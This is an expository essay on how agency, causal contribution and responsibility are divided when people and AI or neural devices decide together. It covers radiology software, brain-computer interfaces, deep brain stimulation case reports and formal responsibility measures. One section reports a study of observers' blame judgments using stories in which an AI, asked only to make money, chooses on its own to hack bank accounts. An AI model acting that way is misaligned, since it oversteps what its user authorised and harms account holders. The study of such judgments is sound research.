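# Attributing agency and responsibility when human and AI cognition are tightly coupled

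## What is being asked, and of which systems

When a person and a machine work out a decision together, each can shape what the other does next, and it becomes hard to say which of them drove the result and who should answer for it. This difficulty arises for doctors who read scans with software, paralysed people who speak through a brain implant, and patients who control a tremor with electrical pulses to the brain. A coupled system is a person and a device or program that continuously affect each other while producing one judgment or action. Its AI component is the part that selects outputs by a learned or adaptive algorithm.

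A doctor at a busy hospital uses AI software that selects which of a patient's scans she sees, ranks the findings, and drafts her conclusion, including a treatment. She reads the draft, changes a phrase and approves it. The treatment harms the patient, for a reason that was visible in one of the scans the software left out.

Much of this workflow already exists. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore report the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first unaided and then, after a four-week break, with software that ordered the films by urgency and tagged each suspected finding with a probability and a heat map. Tags that the radiologist accepted went straight into a report template. Unlike the imagined doctor's system, the software did not recommend treatments.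 The median time per report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal films. Radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases but added one that the software had not flagged in only 3.1%. Nobody checked the reports against later diagnoses, so the 3.1% could mean that the software missed little or that people seldom look for findings that are not on the list.

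### Six questions in one

Asking "Who decided?" about the doctor combines six questions. The first is about contribution, or how much of the conclusion came from the filter, the ranking and the draft, and how much came from her. The second is about control. She could have rejected the draft with a click, but she could hardly have objected to the absence of a scan she did not know existed. The third is about self-knowledge. If she later says that she weighed the evidence and chose the treatment on its merits, she may be wrong, because people sometimes give sincere but false explanations of what they did (psychologists call this confabulation).

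It is also unclear how many agents there are. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of people and AI systems as tightly coupled but still distinct agencies, though it concedes that the boundary of a hybrid system can be ambiguous. Another question is whether the choice was the doctor's own, meaning it expressed her values and way of reasoning. The last question is who is accountable, meaning who has to explain the outcome to the patient and bear its consequences, whether or not they are to blame.

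Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The doctor may have contributed almost nothing and still had control over the treatment, because she could have withheld approval. She may be accountable as the treating physician while being sincerely mistaken about why she approved it. A doctor can also judge for herself in one part of a decision and follow the AI in another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which doctors in specialist training read breast images alongside erroneous AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. In 4.3% of evaluations, they classified the case incorrectly but chose the right management.

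### From the screen to the electrode

Coupled systems differ in how close the machine is to the brain and in what passes between them. An assistant on a screen is the most distant. A doctor using one sends it clicks, text and edits, and it returns images, rankings and prose, all of which reach her through her eyes. She can look away from it or close it.

A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer, prosthesis or speech device. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man, paralysed by the nerve disease ALS, who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that drives speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network converts the recorded activity into probabilities for English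 speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and language modelling then produces the most likely string of words. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them and rate their accuracy. Of 183,060 sentences, the system decoded 53.3% completely correctly, he corrected another 12.9%, and 26.1% were mostly correct. One output that he marked as incorrect, "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", is odd but fluent, and a listener might well have taken it for his own words. The interface only reads from his brain, so he receives its output through his ordinary senses.

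Deep brain stimulation (DBS) works in the opposite direction, with implanted electrodes delivering electrical pulses to structures deep in the brain. An open-loop stimulator uses settings that a clinician has fixed, whatever the patient is doing and however the brain responds. The patient's condition affects the device's output only when someone reprogrammes it. This is a loose coupling by the definition above, and the device has no AI component.

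A closed-loop stimulator adjusts its output to the brain activity it records, so signals pass in both directions without a person in between. Current versions, as described in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), track beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that is abnormally strong when patients are slow and stiff. Some controllers switch stimulation on when the rhythm crosses a single threshold. Others use an upper and a lower threshold and update every few minutes. Clinicians set these thresholds and have to review them as the disease and the medication change. The device adjusts its own settings, but within limits set by a person, and its rule is more like a thermostat's than like the doctor's software. Such devices are on the market. Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of its system for Parkinson's disease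 in February 2025.

The same design looks more troubling when it targets mood. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* extends a real case into a hypothetical one, in which a woman whose closed-loop device treats her depression attends a close friend's funeral and finds that she is not really sad. The device has classified her grief as worsening illness and counteracted it. Koeglsperger and colleagues regard adaptive control of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's patients as still exploratory, so the case illustrates a risk of the design rather than what current devices do. It also shows why authorship is hard to trace, perhaps even for the patient, when signals run both ways between person and device. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, argues that it may be impossible to infer from a behaviour or an emotional state whether the person or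 the implant initiated it, unless researchers have first worked out which effects the device is disposed to produce.

### Constituting a judgment or correcting it

A machine's closeness to the brain is a poor guide to how much it shapes what someone thinks. A Parkinson's stimulator in the skull supplies no opinions, while software on a doctor's desk can supply her conclusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies human involvement by its causal role. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. On an older scale of automation, one level has the computer carry out a suggestion if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.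 The scale treats this step as one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind, because the computer now acts if the human does nothing.

A mandatory sign-off counts as constitutive, however routine it has become, so the doctor has a constitutive role in the treatment decision. But the classification depends on which process is being considered, and the filtering of scans is a separate process that runs without her. Her role there is corrective if she can reopen the discarded scans; otherwise she has none. The hospital might still have a role, since Baum and Laux also recognise correction at a distance, in which people audit past outputs and adjust the system, or set limits before it runs and revise them later. The clinician who sets a stimulator's thresholds seems to fit this last description.

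None of this shows that the doctor's involvement did any good. Baum and Laux stress that someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is constitutive but provides no oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and is in a position to do so.

The second dimension of their taxonomy concerns thought rather than causation. Human and machine form a *hybrid* intelligence when the person's judgment could not have had the same content without the machine's representations, as when an augmented-reality display shows a surgeon tissue boundaries and risk zones she could not otherwise perceive. They are *complementary* when the person could in principle have reached the same judgment independently, as when a judge weighs a reoffending score alongside her own legal reasoning. Baum and Laux allow for degrees between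 the two. Their hardest case is an intensive-care clinician who, after long use of a warning system, has come to perceive risk in the terms its models use, even when she decides to overrule it.

Baum and Laux classify a radiologist who reviews AI-flagged mammograms as complementary, because she herself examines the image and the patient's history. The filter in the doctor's case does not obviously change that classification, since it alters what data she has, which they distinguish from altering how she perceives or reasons. The draft is a harder case because it gives her a finished line of reasoning. But another competent doctor with the full set of scans could presumably have written the same conclusion, right or wrong, so on a strict reading of the test she remains complementary. If years of working with the ranking have taught her to see scans in its terms, she moves toward the hybrid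 end.

Read strictly, the test is limited because it considers what someone could have thought unaided, but not whether they did any thinking. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, imagine a graduate student who has a language model draft her argument, polishes the phrasing, and later struggles to explain or defend it. She may have been capable of producing the whole argument herself, in which case she would pass as complementary even though the reasoning was not hers. She failed to exercise what Kuhn and colleagues call epistemic agency, the capacity to initiate, monitor, validate and take responsibility for one's own ways of arriving at knowledge. A doctor who approves drafts in 12 seconds may be in the same position.

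### Acting, feeling that one acts, and being responsible

Agency is the capacity to act, and the exercise of that capacity. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's body and the external environment, as Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) define it in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*. The two usually go together, but neurological patients show that either can occur alone. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of a patient, CR, whose left side was paralysed and who insisted that her left arm worked. When asked to move it, she tried and after a few seconds seemed satisfied with the result, so she had a sense of agency although the arm had not moved. *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* describes anarchic hand, a condition in which the hand moves independently of the patient's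 intentions. The patient knows that the hand is hers and that it is moving, but has no sense of controlling it. The doctor's feeling of having decided is therefore evidence about her experience, and may not match what happened.

Richter also divides agency into grades. An animal that heads for food has minimal, intentional agency. Autonomous agency requires awareness of one's own plans and how to adapt them, and morally responsible agency requires recognising a principle as a reason for acting. On Richter's account, machines can select means and even reorder aims within a goal that someone has set, as when a car's navigation picks a detour, but they cannot act on a principle. People may hand over the reordering of aims only while they can still understand, challenge and interrupt it. The doctor's filter fails that condition if she cannot find out what it removed.

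"Responsible" is as ambiguous as "decided". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense of responsibility | Meaning | Example from the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having contributed to the outcome, with no verdict of blame | The filter, which removed the scan that would have prevented the harm |
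| Role | Having tasks or duties that attach to a position | The doctor, whose job includes checking the draft |
| Moral | Being a fitting target of praise or blame | The doctor, if she ignored a notice that scans were missing |
| Legal | Being liable to punishment or to pay compensation | The hospital, if the law makes it pay for its employee's negligence |

Porter and colleagues count something as causally responsible for an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for that outcome. The filter and the doctor's approval can therefore both be causes, and neither has to be the main one. Moral responsibility further requires that the person could, practically, have chosen otherwise and was in a position to foresee the consequences. Whether the doctor was in a position to foresee them depends largely on what she knew, or should have known, about the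 filter. The AI component can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues assign it neither duties nor blame because they hold that it cannot choose to act differently. Legal responsibility can be vicarious, which, as *What's my role?* (2024) points out, requires no causal contribution.

### Why the evidence comes from the clinic

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from patients, because clinicians can often tell where an influence such as a new injury acted on the brain, or can turn an influence on and off. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* gives the classic example of damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, which impairs speech production. A brain scan showing that a region is active during speech would establish only a correlation.

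In awake surgery, surgeons can switch an electrical current on and off at a chosen site in the brain while the patient performs a task. *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery* shows that errors and response speed both vary with when the current starts and stops. Stimulation can also separate acting from the feeling of acting. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, current in the supplementary motor areas, which help prepare movement, can produce an urge to move a limb that stays still, while current in the primary motor area can make patients perceive their own movements as imposed from outside.

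The program's influence on the doctor is harder to isolate. Unlike an electrode's stimulation, a draft conclusion contains reasons, which she can assess, adopt or skim past. Closing the program would not undo habits she formed while using it. The Singapore study came closest to switching this kind of influence on and off, because its radiologists read the same films with and without the software. But it timed their reports and did not test whether the software made their judgments better or worse.

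## How much each part contributed to a decision

The simplest way to find out what a part contributed is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without it. If so, the part was a cause. By this counterfactual test, the filter in the doctor's case was a cause of the harm, assuming she would have noticed the warning in the missing scan. Switching off a patient's stimulator is a real-life version of the same test.

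The test fails when the person and the machine would each have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose a hospital starts a treatment if either the doctor or the program recommends it, and both do. If either recommendation were removed, the treatment would still go ahead because of the other. By the test, neither recommendation caused the treatment, even though nothing else caused it.

### Counting the changes

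Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, repair the test by letting other facts vary as well. A part is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after other facts are changed. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. A part that is not a cause has degree 0.

Their main example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. One voter's change of mind would make no difference, but if five others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and that voter's ballot would have decided it. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have had degree 1.

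In the hospital where either recommendation is enough, removing one makes the other decisive. Each is therefore one change away from being decisive, so the doctor and the program get 1/2 each. If the hospital required both recommendations, they would get 1 each. The numbers are not shares of a whole, since they have no fixed total.

In the imagined doctor's case, by contrast, no treatment starts without her approval, so her approval has degree 1. If the draft and her own reading of the scans would each have been enough to make her approve, each has degree 1/2. The value of "the doctor's contribution" therefore depends on whether it means her approval or her reading of the scans.

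It also matters whether the doctor did the reasoning. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. A model that records only who threw makes both throws causes and gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A finer model that also records whose rock hit gives Billy 0. A doctor who accepts the draft without working through the scans is in Billy's position as far as her own reasoning goes, because it would have led to the same conclusion but she never did it.

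The degree can also fail to reflect large differences in power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. If the first voter can split the block, the second still has degree 1/2, because one change (an even split) would make the single vote decisive. If all 1,000 votes must go to the same candidate, the single vote can never matter and its degree is 0. The degree therefore depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. In a hospital, it is often debatable whether the program could have recommended something else for a patient or whether its design rules that out.

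Nothing so far accounts for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern do this by defining an act's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible beforehand. In their example, a doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the drug kills the patient. The treatment may have degree of responsibility 1, but its degree of blame is 0 if the doctor had no idea of the side effect. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, and the degree of blame is high when calculated from what the doctor should have known. Because the definition leaves out intentions and alternative actions, Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a measure of moral blame.

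Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the counterfactual test to the whole arrangement. They compare two systems. In one, the AI decides when it is confident and passes the other cases to a person. In the other, the person decides every case. They call a wrong decision avoidable if the person alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. They assign avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. They assign an inevitable error to the person if the AI passed her the case. If it did not, they assign the error to the AI and the designer, reasoning that the AI ought to have asked her, even though asking would have changed nothing. That last step applies a standard of conduct rather than measuring contribution. Still, the comparison suits the filter well, because it shows whether this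 doctor, given all the scans, would have made the same mistake.

### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

These methods require someone to know what would have happened otherwise. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, work instead from the statistics of many decisions. They use entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The human share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

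$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,\,Y_a,\,Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

Here Z is the action carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the machine acquired, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. When a program makes one of two recommendations, Y, and a person makes the final choice, X, the formula reduces to H(X | Y)/H(X).

Suppose a program recommends surgery for half of the patients and medication for the other half, and a doctor follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. Her decisions then also split evenly, so the total uncertainty about each decision is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces that uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is about 0.47. If she follows 99% of the recommendations, her share falls to about 0.08. Her share is far from proportional to how often she overrides the program, since overriding one recommendation in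 ten gives her nearly half.

Douer and Meyer predict the human share before a system is in use by modeling the person and the machine as two detectors that look at different evidence about the same case. Each detector's sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average signal and the average noise. They assume a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is and has the same priorities. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the human share drops below 20%. If the two are equally good, it is 40–60%, and if they are equally poor, it is 60–80%, because a poor machine gives even a poor judge little useful information.

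Douer and Meyer's measure of how much a person contributes gives the same value whether the machine needs her approval or acts unless she stops it, as long as the same choices result. Baum and Laux regard the move from approval to veto as a change in kind, from making a decision to correcting one. Douer and Meyer's model also leaves out time, which usually makes a veto harder to use than an approval.

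### Predicted, measured and felt

People are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors and judged whether a rectangle on a screen came from a set of longer, defective items or a set of shorter, intact ones. The two sets overlapped a lot for half of the students (a sensitivity of 1) and less for the other half (2.3). A classification system displayed its verdict as a red or green square. Every student worked with a weak system (sensitivity 1) and a strong one (2.3) for 100 trials each, and the first 50 were mainly for practice. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

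Douer and Meyer calculated each student's measured share from the student's choices. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, and turned the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for felt contribution.

| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
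| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were roughly right except when weak students had a strong system. Those students overestimated themselves and overrode the system far too often, which largely explains their high share. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the coloured square every time.

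A second experiment, with 30 students who were all weak judges, replicated this result (12% predicted, 43% measured). It also paired them with an equally sensitive system that was set to flag almost every defect, which caused false alarms for 65% of the intact items. The model predicts that a rational person will rely on this system much less, and the students' measured share rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

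Average felt contribution closely followed average measured contribution across six conditions, with a correlation of 0.94, but this is weak evidence about individuals. In both experiments, the conditions were linked to students' felt contribution most strongly through their opinion of the system's quality, and less through how much they had actually contributed. People may therefore partly infer their own share from how good the machine seems.

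The students also distinguished contribution from responsibility. Weak students who used the strong system rated their own contribution at 2.5, but they gave an average rating of 4.3 to the statement that a human aided by this system remains responsible for the classification.

Douer and Meyer predict the human share from how well each party performs alone. Newer evidence suggests that this omits how well a person works with the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) find that the people who solve problems best alone are not necessarily those who do best with an AI, and that people who are better at inferring what the AI knows collaborate with it more effectively. In their data on one-way AI advice (1,621 people and 65,840 answers), people gained only where the AI was right and lost wherever it was wrong. A measure of how much the advice influenced them would not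 distinguish the gains from the losses.

### A single past decision

An average over many decisions cannot show how much the person and the machine each contributed to one patient's treatment. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two measures for single events. The first uses three estimates of the probabilities: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's own information alone, and one that combines both correctly. It calculates how far the combined estimate is from each of the other two, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The human share is the distance to the machine's estimate divided by the sum of the two distances, so it is larger when the combined estimate is closer to the person's.

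In the paper's worked example, a system announces a signal, which alone would put the probability of a signal at 72%. The person has seen strong evidence against a signal, which alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. This lies 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person supplied about 79% of the information, even though the system is the better detector on average.

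The second measure scores how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best available action. The score is 1 when the two are equal. In the example, the person ignores the alarm, which is the best choice when the probability that the signal is real is 8%. The signal turns out to be real and the person loses 20 points, but the score is still 1 because the decision was right given the evidence at the time.

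Both measures have drawbacks. The reasonableness score uses an exponential function of the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten can turn a near tie into a score close to 0, even though it does not change which action is better. The information share describes what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from the person's evidence, so it cannot show whether the person reasoned at all. Neither measure helps with the filter, because both take the doctor's information as given, and her problem was that she never received a scan.

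### When agreement looks like obedience

A deeper problem with the average measure is that it can't distinguish copying from independent agreement. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients need surgery, and that a doctor and a program each judge correctly 99.5% of the time whether a patient needs it, with unrelated errors. The doctor never sees the program's output. They still agree in about 99% of cases, so her share is 0.08, the same as if she had copied 99% of the recommendations. Reversing the formula, so that it treats her decisions as known, gives the program a share of 0. The remaining 0.92 is overlap that belongs to neither of them and arises because both are tracking the same patients' conditions.

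Random behaviour scores high because Douer and Meyer's model assumes that no noise arises inside the system, so any uncertainty the machine leaves counts as the person's contribution. A doctor who ignores both the scans and the program and tosses a coin has a share of 1. One who follows the program but overrides a tenth of its recommendations at random gets 0.47, the same as a colleague whose overrides catch the program's mistakes. A doctor who always does the opposite of what the program recommends scores 0, since she is as predictable as one who always follows its recommendations.

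Douer and Meyer designed the average measure mainly for people who plan such systems, and describe it as the person's *unique* contribution. The careful doctor's value of 0.08 is useful to a hospital that wants to know what would change if the program replaced her, because only about one decision in a hundred would come out differently. Someone who reads the figure as a history of how she reached her decisions would be misled.

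### What causal structure adds

Such a history requires knowing which arrows run between the scans, the program and the doctor, and how each of them responds to its inputs. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, show why statistics alone are not enough. Two variables with a common cause can be strongly related although neither affects the other, which is the careful doctor's situation. Statistics can also miss real influence. If a program copies a triage nurse's note into its recommendation, the recommendation adds no information to the note, and a measure that holds the note fixed gives the recommendation zero influence even if the doctor acts on nothing else. Janzing and colleagues instead treat each arrow as a communication channel, corrupt the one in question, and measure how far the distribution of all the variables shifts.

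Two experiments would show most of the differences between the doctors above. If an investigator changed the recommendation but not the scans, the copying doctor's decisions would flip and the careful doctor's would stay the same. Changing the scans but not the recommendation would then separate the doctor whose overrides respond to evidence from the one who overrides at random.

Even an experiment that randomizes a program's recommendations cannot always show whether a recommendation decided a particular case. Suppose one doctor tosses a coin to choose between two treatments, while another tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the program's recommendation or do the opposite. Over many patients their records look identical, and randomizing the recommendations would leave both doctors' averages unchanged. Yet in every case, a different recommendation would have changed the second doctor's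 choice but not the first's. Only someone who knew how each doctor used the coin could tell them apart. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the causal graph and the observed statistics together do not determine what would have happened in a particular case.

Their paper also separates what a part adds from what it passes on. If train A's delay holds up train B, which then holds up train C, B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it added to what it inherited from A. To calculate such contributions, they rewrite the final outcome as a function of what each part added, then measure how much learning one addition reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The reduction depends on which additions are already known, so they average over every order in which the additions could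 be learned, and the resulting shares do add up to the total.

Applied to the doctor's software, this would keep an investigator from blaming the draft for an omission that came from the filter. An investigator who did not know about the filter would make that mistake. In the same paper's example, three authors each add one section to a document and pass it on. The last author could have corrected all three sections, so a person's control over a result can exceed their contribution to it. A doctor who signs a draft written by software is like a last author who adds almost nothing. The comparison fails for the filter's omission, because the last author can see every section and the doctor could not see the missing scan.

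All this assumes that influence runs in one direction, from scans to program to doctor. In a long exchange with an AI assistant, influence runs both ways, and the assistant may change what the person is trying to achieve. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents CoTrace, a method that extracts goals and requirements from a log of alternating human and AI turns and estimates what each side contributed to them. It counts only explicitly stated goals, so it could miss an aim that the assistant implied and the person adopted without comment. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) reports findings that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of such work and more on small decisions, which users do not always notice. It also argues that even a complete trace would only be evidence about accountability, because a trace cannot show whether a contribution was legitimate.

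### How observers divide cause and blame

Courts and the public mostly judge such cases without any of these measures. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read short stories in which the actions of a person and an AI system together lead to bank accounts being hacked. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the outcome, how much it was to blame, and how able it was to foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

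In some versions, the person told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In others, the person only asked it to make money, and the AI chose on its own to hack accounts. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking.

| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
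| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other committed it, participants rated the human as the greater cause in either role. When the instruction was innocent, they held whoever chose the hacking more responsible, but rated a human who did so 94 for blame and an AI 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that carries out orders as having little autonomy, whereas a human can always refuse.

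Participants did not seem to apply the counterfactual test. In both stories where one party ordered the hacking, they judged the outcome about as likely without the human as without the AI. They still rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, by about 20 points when the human gave the order and about 28 when the AI did.

The ratings also depended on how many parties the story named. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the user lower and the AI about the same. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had again asked only for money, but the user's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, and the average blame rating fell from 50 to 28. A lawyer might get a similar effect by describing the doctor's software as a filter, a ranking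 and a drafting tool, without changing any fact about what the doctor did.

Results may differ in hospital cases, because nobody in the doctor's case intended harm or broke the law. Carro and Lagnado note that earlier results are mixed. They also note that Qiao and colleagues found fairly similar ratings of cause and blame for people and AI systems in healthcare.

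## Deep brain stimulation and choices that depend on the device

Some patients choose differently when their brain stimulator is off. Since the current gives them no reasons, no argument brought the difference about.

### Why electrodes for movement can affect mood

In Parkinson's disease, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine gradually die, and patients become slow, stiff and often shaky. Doctors first try to replace the dopamine with drugs. If the drugs cause involuntary movements or fail to control the tremor, surgeons may implant electrodes, most often in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. A generator under the skin sends more than 100 pulses a second through the electrodes, day and night. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect to a lesion, because the current seems to weaken the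 cortex's influence on the nucleus.

The upper outer part of the nucleus belongs to motor circuits, while the regions nearer the midline serve thought and emotion, according to *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Life Events*, a case report with a literature review. Current meant for the motor part can spread to these other regions or to the substantia nigra just below. Each electrode has several contacts along its length, so a clinician can shift the current by choosing a higher or lower one.

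More precise targeting would not remove the problem entirely. Herz, Frank and colleagues argue that even current confined to motor circuits would affect decisions, because the brain does not handle decisions and movement separately. A fox stalking a hare, for example, has to keep the hare in sight, follow it and judge when to pounce at the same time.

### Five patients

A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease entered hospital in a manic state caused by deep brain stimulation, three years after surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) reports that he behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his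 bed. No setting avoided both the mania and the severe Parkinson's symptoms. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), retelling the case, add that the margin between the two states had shrunk as his disease progressed.

The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move about and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide when he was not stimulated, and in that state he chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward. He went there under a legal commitment order, as he had wished. He then had to live with his decision in a state in which his doctors did not think him able to revise it. One philosopher has suggested that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated. Richter calls this speculative because it rests on an interpretation of the case rather than the patient's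 own testimony.

Other patients have had more room for adjustment. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with no earlier mood disorder who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, after the same operation. Both moved far better than before, and neither complained of any side effect. Their families reported the harmful behaviour, which a clinic relying on the patients' own accounts would have missed. Clinicians readjusted the stimulation, and the hypomania disappeared while the improvement in movement remained.

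Mr. B., a 59-year-old man, had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and drugs and therapy had not helped enough. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain structure central to reward. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, report that his score on a standard severity scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild) within six months, during which he also began behavioural therapy. He felt calm and confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

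The patient's taste in music had not changed for decades. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones, though music had never mattered much to him. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For years afterwards he listened almost only to Cash. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, and paced the room to the songs feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

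These lapses are good evidence that the new taste depended on the current, although they were accidents rather than planned tests. It is less clear how the current produced the taste. Mantione and colleagues suggest that stimulation may have made music more rewarding, changed how his brain processed rhythm and tone, or given him a confidence that Cash's songs suited. They doubt that Cash was a new compulsion, because Mr. B. enjoyed listening, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not distressed when he had to stop. If confidence is the explanation, the current changed his taste by relieving his illness, and another successful treatment might have done the same. The radio broadcast was also a cause, because the electrodes held no information about Cash. Without it, Mr. B. might have taken to some other singer or to none.

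*Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae* reports the case of Mr. R., which is a warning against blaming the device for everything that follows its implantation. He was 66 and had had Parkinson's disease for 15 years when he received electrodes in both subthalamic nuclei, with the lowest contacts in the substantia nigra. He responded so well that his doctors cut his main drug by 80%. He had more energy, and his daughter said it was "like having a teenage boy in the house". About five months after stimulation began, and two weeks after another cut in his medication, he became so agitated on the way to the clinic that he crushed his glasses and cut his face. Clinicians switched the left electrode to a higher contact, and two days later he said his anger had gone. They had increased the total energy delivered, so the location of the current probably mattered more than the amount.

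A year later, Mr. R. became paranoid and began to hallucinate. He believed that teenagers were breaking into his home and tried to get his gun. He also swung his cane at his daughter while she was driving along a cliff road. The first episode made the stimulator an obvious possible cause, but nobody had recently changed its settings, and he began to improve before anybody did. He and his wife then told a psychiatrist about a road collision he had at work four months before the stimulation began. After the collision he had told his supervisor about his illness, and he said the supervisor forced him to retire. He had sued his employer, and he and his wife fought daily. He had also been drinking heavily on the day he swung the cane. The case report attributes the second episode to these stresses, alcohol and cognitive decline. He had not had a psychiatric assessment before surgery, so the clinic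 had had no reason to look for such causes.

A single well-documented case can prove that an influence is possible. Together, these cases make it hard to deny that brain stimulation can make someone lose competence or change what they enjoy. We can't tell from them how common such changes are, because clinicians publish the cases that surprise them.

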